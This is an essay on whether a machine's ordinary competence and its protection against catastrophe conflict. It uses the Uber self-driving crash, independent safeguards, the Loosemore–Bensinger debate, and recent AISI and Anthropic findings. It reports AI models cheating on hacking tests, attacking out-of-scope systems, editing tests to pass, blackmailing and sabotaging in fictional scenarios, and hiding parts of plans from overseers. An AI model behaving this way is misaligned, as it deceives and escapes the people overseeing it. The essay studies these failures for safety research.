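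The car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which biases the result in the system's favour. But when a British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

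Uber's earlier testing gave little warning of the crash. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The test car hit something in only two, once a bent bollard and once a parked car. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of the rear-end crashes. Still, an engineer tuning the brakes from that record alone would have seen more reason to avoid sharp stops than to brake sooner for pedestrians.

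Uber relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency, and about five months before the crash it had gone from two operators per car to one. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It attributes her distraction partly to automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Good ordinary performance can therefore weaken a human safeguard.

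The crash killed one person, and Uber learned from it, so it was not catastrophic in the sense of harm that nobody can learn from. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on and moved its own radars to another frequency. It also phased out the delay and let the car brake to reduce the force of a collision. The crash is good evidence that pressure for smooth performance can weaken protection, but it doesn't show that smooth performance and protection must conflict.

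### The case for separate protection

Chemical plants are an obvious counterexample to the claim that one mechanism must handle both poor performance and catastrophe, because their shutdown equipment is separate from the control system. A broken sensor in the control system doesn't affect the shutdown equipment's readings. Engineers can retune the controls to raise output without changing the shutdown threshold, which they base on the tank's strength rather than on past faults. The shutdown equipment has only one task, so it can stay simple enough to test thoroughly.

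Volvo's emergency braking gave Uber a similar separate safeguard. It detected pedestrians independently of Uber's software, so the error that kept erasing the woman's path would not have affected it. But it conflicted with Uber's system because both used the same brakes and radar frequencies, so Uber switched it off. Separate safeguards work only if designers resolve such conflicts without removing the safeguard.

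Some protection for AI agents can be just as separate. Suppose an agent normally deletes about 200 customer records a day. The company could set the database to refuse more than 1,000 deletions an hour, and let nobody on the agent's development team change that limit. The limit bounds the loss however likely a catastrophe is, so the operator doesn't need to know whether the chance is one in ten million or one in a billion. The drawback is that a legitimate clean-up of 50,000 records would take 50 hours unless someone approved an exception.

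Pressure in a tank is dangerous above a certain value whatever caused it, but few measurements of an AI agent's work have a threshold like that. A limit on outgoing data would stop an agent from copying an entire database, but not from sending out one stolen password or a short set of instructions for making a weapon. To catch those, a monitor has to judge what the message means, and it will make many of the same judgments when it looks for ordinary mistakes. Unlike gas in a tank, an agent can also search for a way around a safeguard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a second way through a service that the company had just repaired.

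Even with a separate limit, someone still has to interpret the alarm. If the database blocks the agent's attempt to delete 5,000 records in an hour, someone must decide whether the cause is a bug or an attack before letting the agent continue. A company that assumes it is a bug may just raise the limit.

The claim is therefore too strong as a rule for designing safeguards. Where harm requires something countable, such as money, deletions or network connections, companies can and should keep a separate limit for the worst cases. The claim is much more convincing for monitors that interpret an agent's behaviour and for the people who respond to alarms.

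### Whether competence brings safety

An older dispute concerns the stronger claim that the checks which make a machine competent also make it safe. It began with a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. Suppose developers train a neural network to recognise smiling human faces and make those smiles a machine's goal. During development, when the machine could only make people smile in ordinary ways, it would seem to work. Once it became extremely capable, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network counts them as smiles.

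The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in 2006 that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) developed this objection with another popular example, a machine that is supposed to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure.

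Loosemore argues that a highly intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its information is incomplete and it has to cut its calculations short. When its programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it would therefore have strong evidence of a mistake. To carry on, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they were not.

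In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that a machine with this flaw would have ignored evidence in similar ways throughout its development, so it could never have become so capable. He expects successful designs to weigh very large numbers of weak constraints at once, much as he thinks human minds do. In such a machine, sanity checks would make up all of the intelligence's work rather than being added to it, and code that compared each plan with the designers' intentions would have final control over whether the plan went ahead.

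Rob Bensinger replied on LessWrong that understanding what someone meant is different from caring about it. A very capable machine could know exactly what its programmers wanted and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. The programmers cannot rely on its later intelligence to fix that goal, because they have to specify it while the machine is still too limited to understand the instruction. Telling it to become good once it is clever enough doesn't solve the problem, since they would still have to define "good" well enough for it to aim at the right thing.

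Loosemore's argument works well for mistaken beliefs. A machine that wrongly believes a bridge will hold will fail to get its lorry across, so it has a reason to listen to anyone who points out the error. A wrongly specified goal is different. As one commenter on Loosemore's essay objected, a machine built to maximise one measure of benevolence could learn that its programmers had meant another and still have no reason to switch, because switching would be a mistake by its own measure.

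The same distinction weakens the argument about development. Training tends to correct errors that lower an agent's score, such as often misremembering where files are, because they make the agent fail its tasks. But if an agent gets its reward by editing a test so that it passes, training may strengthen the habit. Development can therefore leave errors in the scoring uncorrected.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a check with the programmers would be enough. If the machine's goal is to make them satisfied with its code, altering their brains might be the best way to achieve it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a similar example, an imaginary wish-granting device that treats the pressing of its "Regret Button" as extremely undesirable. The device prevents this by dropping a burning beam on its user before she can reach the button.

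Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would alter their brains before consulting them. This is a good reply if the machine must consult them before every action, including that one. It doesn't work if their approval is just another result for the machine to maximise. Even under the stricter rule, the machine has to describe its plan to the programmers, and it could get their approval by leaving out the unpleasant parts.

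### What recent models show

Bensinger's argument assumed that programmers would write a machine's goal directly in code. Language models instead learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from further training, so they pick up much about what people mean. They are also neural networks, which Loosemore considered closer to his preferred design than machines that reason by formal logic. He might not accept them as examples of that design, but they are the best evidence available on whether competence makes a machine safe.

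AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model took a forbidden shortcut or went outside the scope of the task. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes cheated without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the test software for the answer.

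In some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. This is fairly direct evidence for Bensinger's distinction, since recognising the issue did not stop the model. But many cases are less clear, because the models often wrote nothing about the action that counted as cheating. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding, in which case the models may not have known what the testers wanted.

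The results are harder to reconcile with Loosemore's view that a machine with this kind of flaw could not become very capable. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and suggested that the details of each model's training matter more. In separate AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Hacking tests encourage models to look for ways around obstacles, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work. But the results show that a model can become highly capable and still break rules in pursuit of a goal.

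Anthropic's experiments give Loosemore's side some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional situations that tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The older model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. In one example, a blackmailing model acknowledged in its reasoning that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but put its assigned goal first.

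The researchers compared several kinds of further training:

| What the model trained on | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Similar situations, with correct behaviour | 15% |
| Similar situations, with correct behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour helped only a little, while examples that also explained the reasons helped much more. Training on advice to a person facing a dilemma was especially effective, even though the model didn't face the dilemma itself and this training used far less data than training on similar situations. The improvement also appeared in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. So a model can learn principles that guide its conduct in unfamiliar situations, which is roughly what Loosemore hoped for and what Bensinger's argument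 made look very difficult.

But this did not come automatically with intelligence. The researchers had to supply the reasoning, and its quality mattered. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward. That is the danger in the company that rewards passing tests, and it probably explains some of the cheating AISI observed.

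The experiments also show that a safeguard can fix a familiar fault and leave a worse one in place. Training on situations similar to the test reduced misconduct on the test but did not improve the results of separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

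Two models can even have different values after the same final training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced this result in *Model Spec Midtraining* by first giving the models different documents about their intended character. A developer who checked only the behaviour covered by the final training might miss the difference. To learn whether a remedy for ordinary misconduct also protects against something worse, developers need to test the model in situations they have deliberately kept out of its training.
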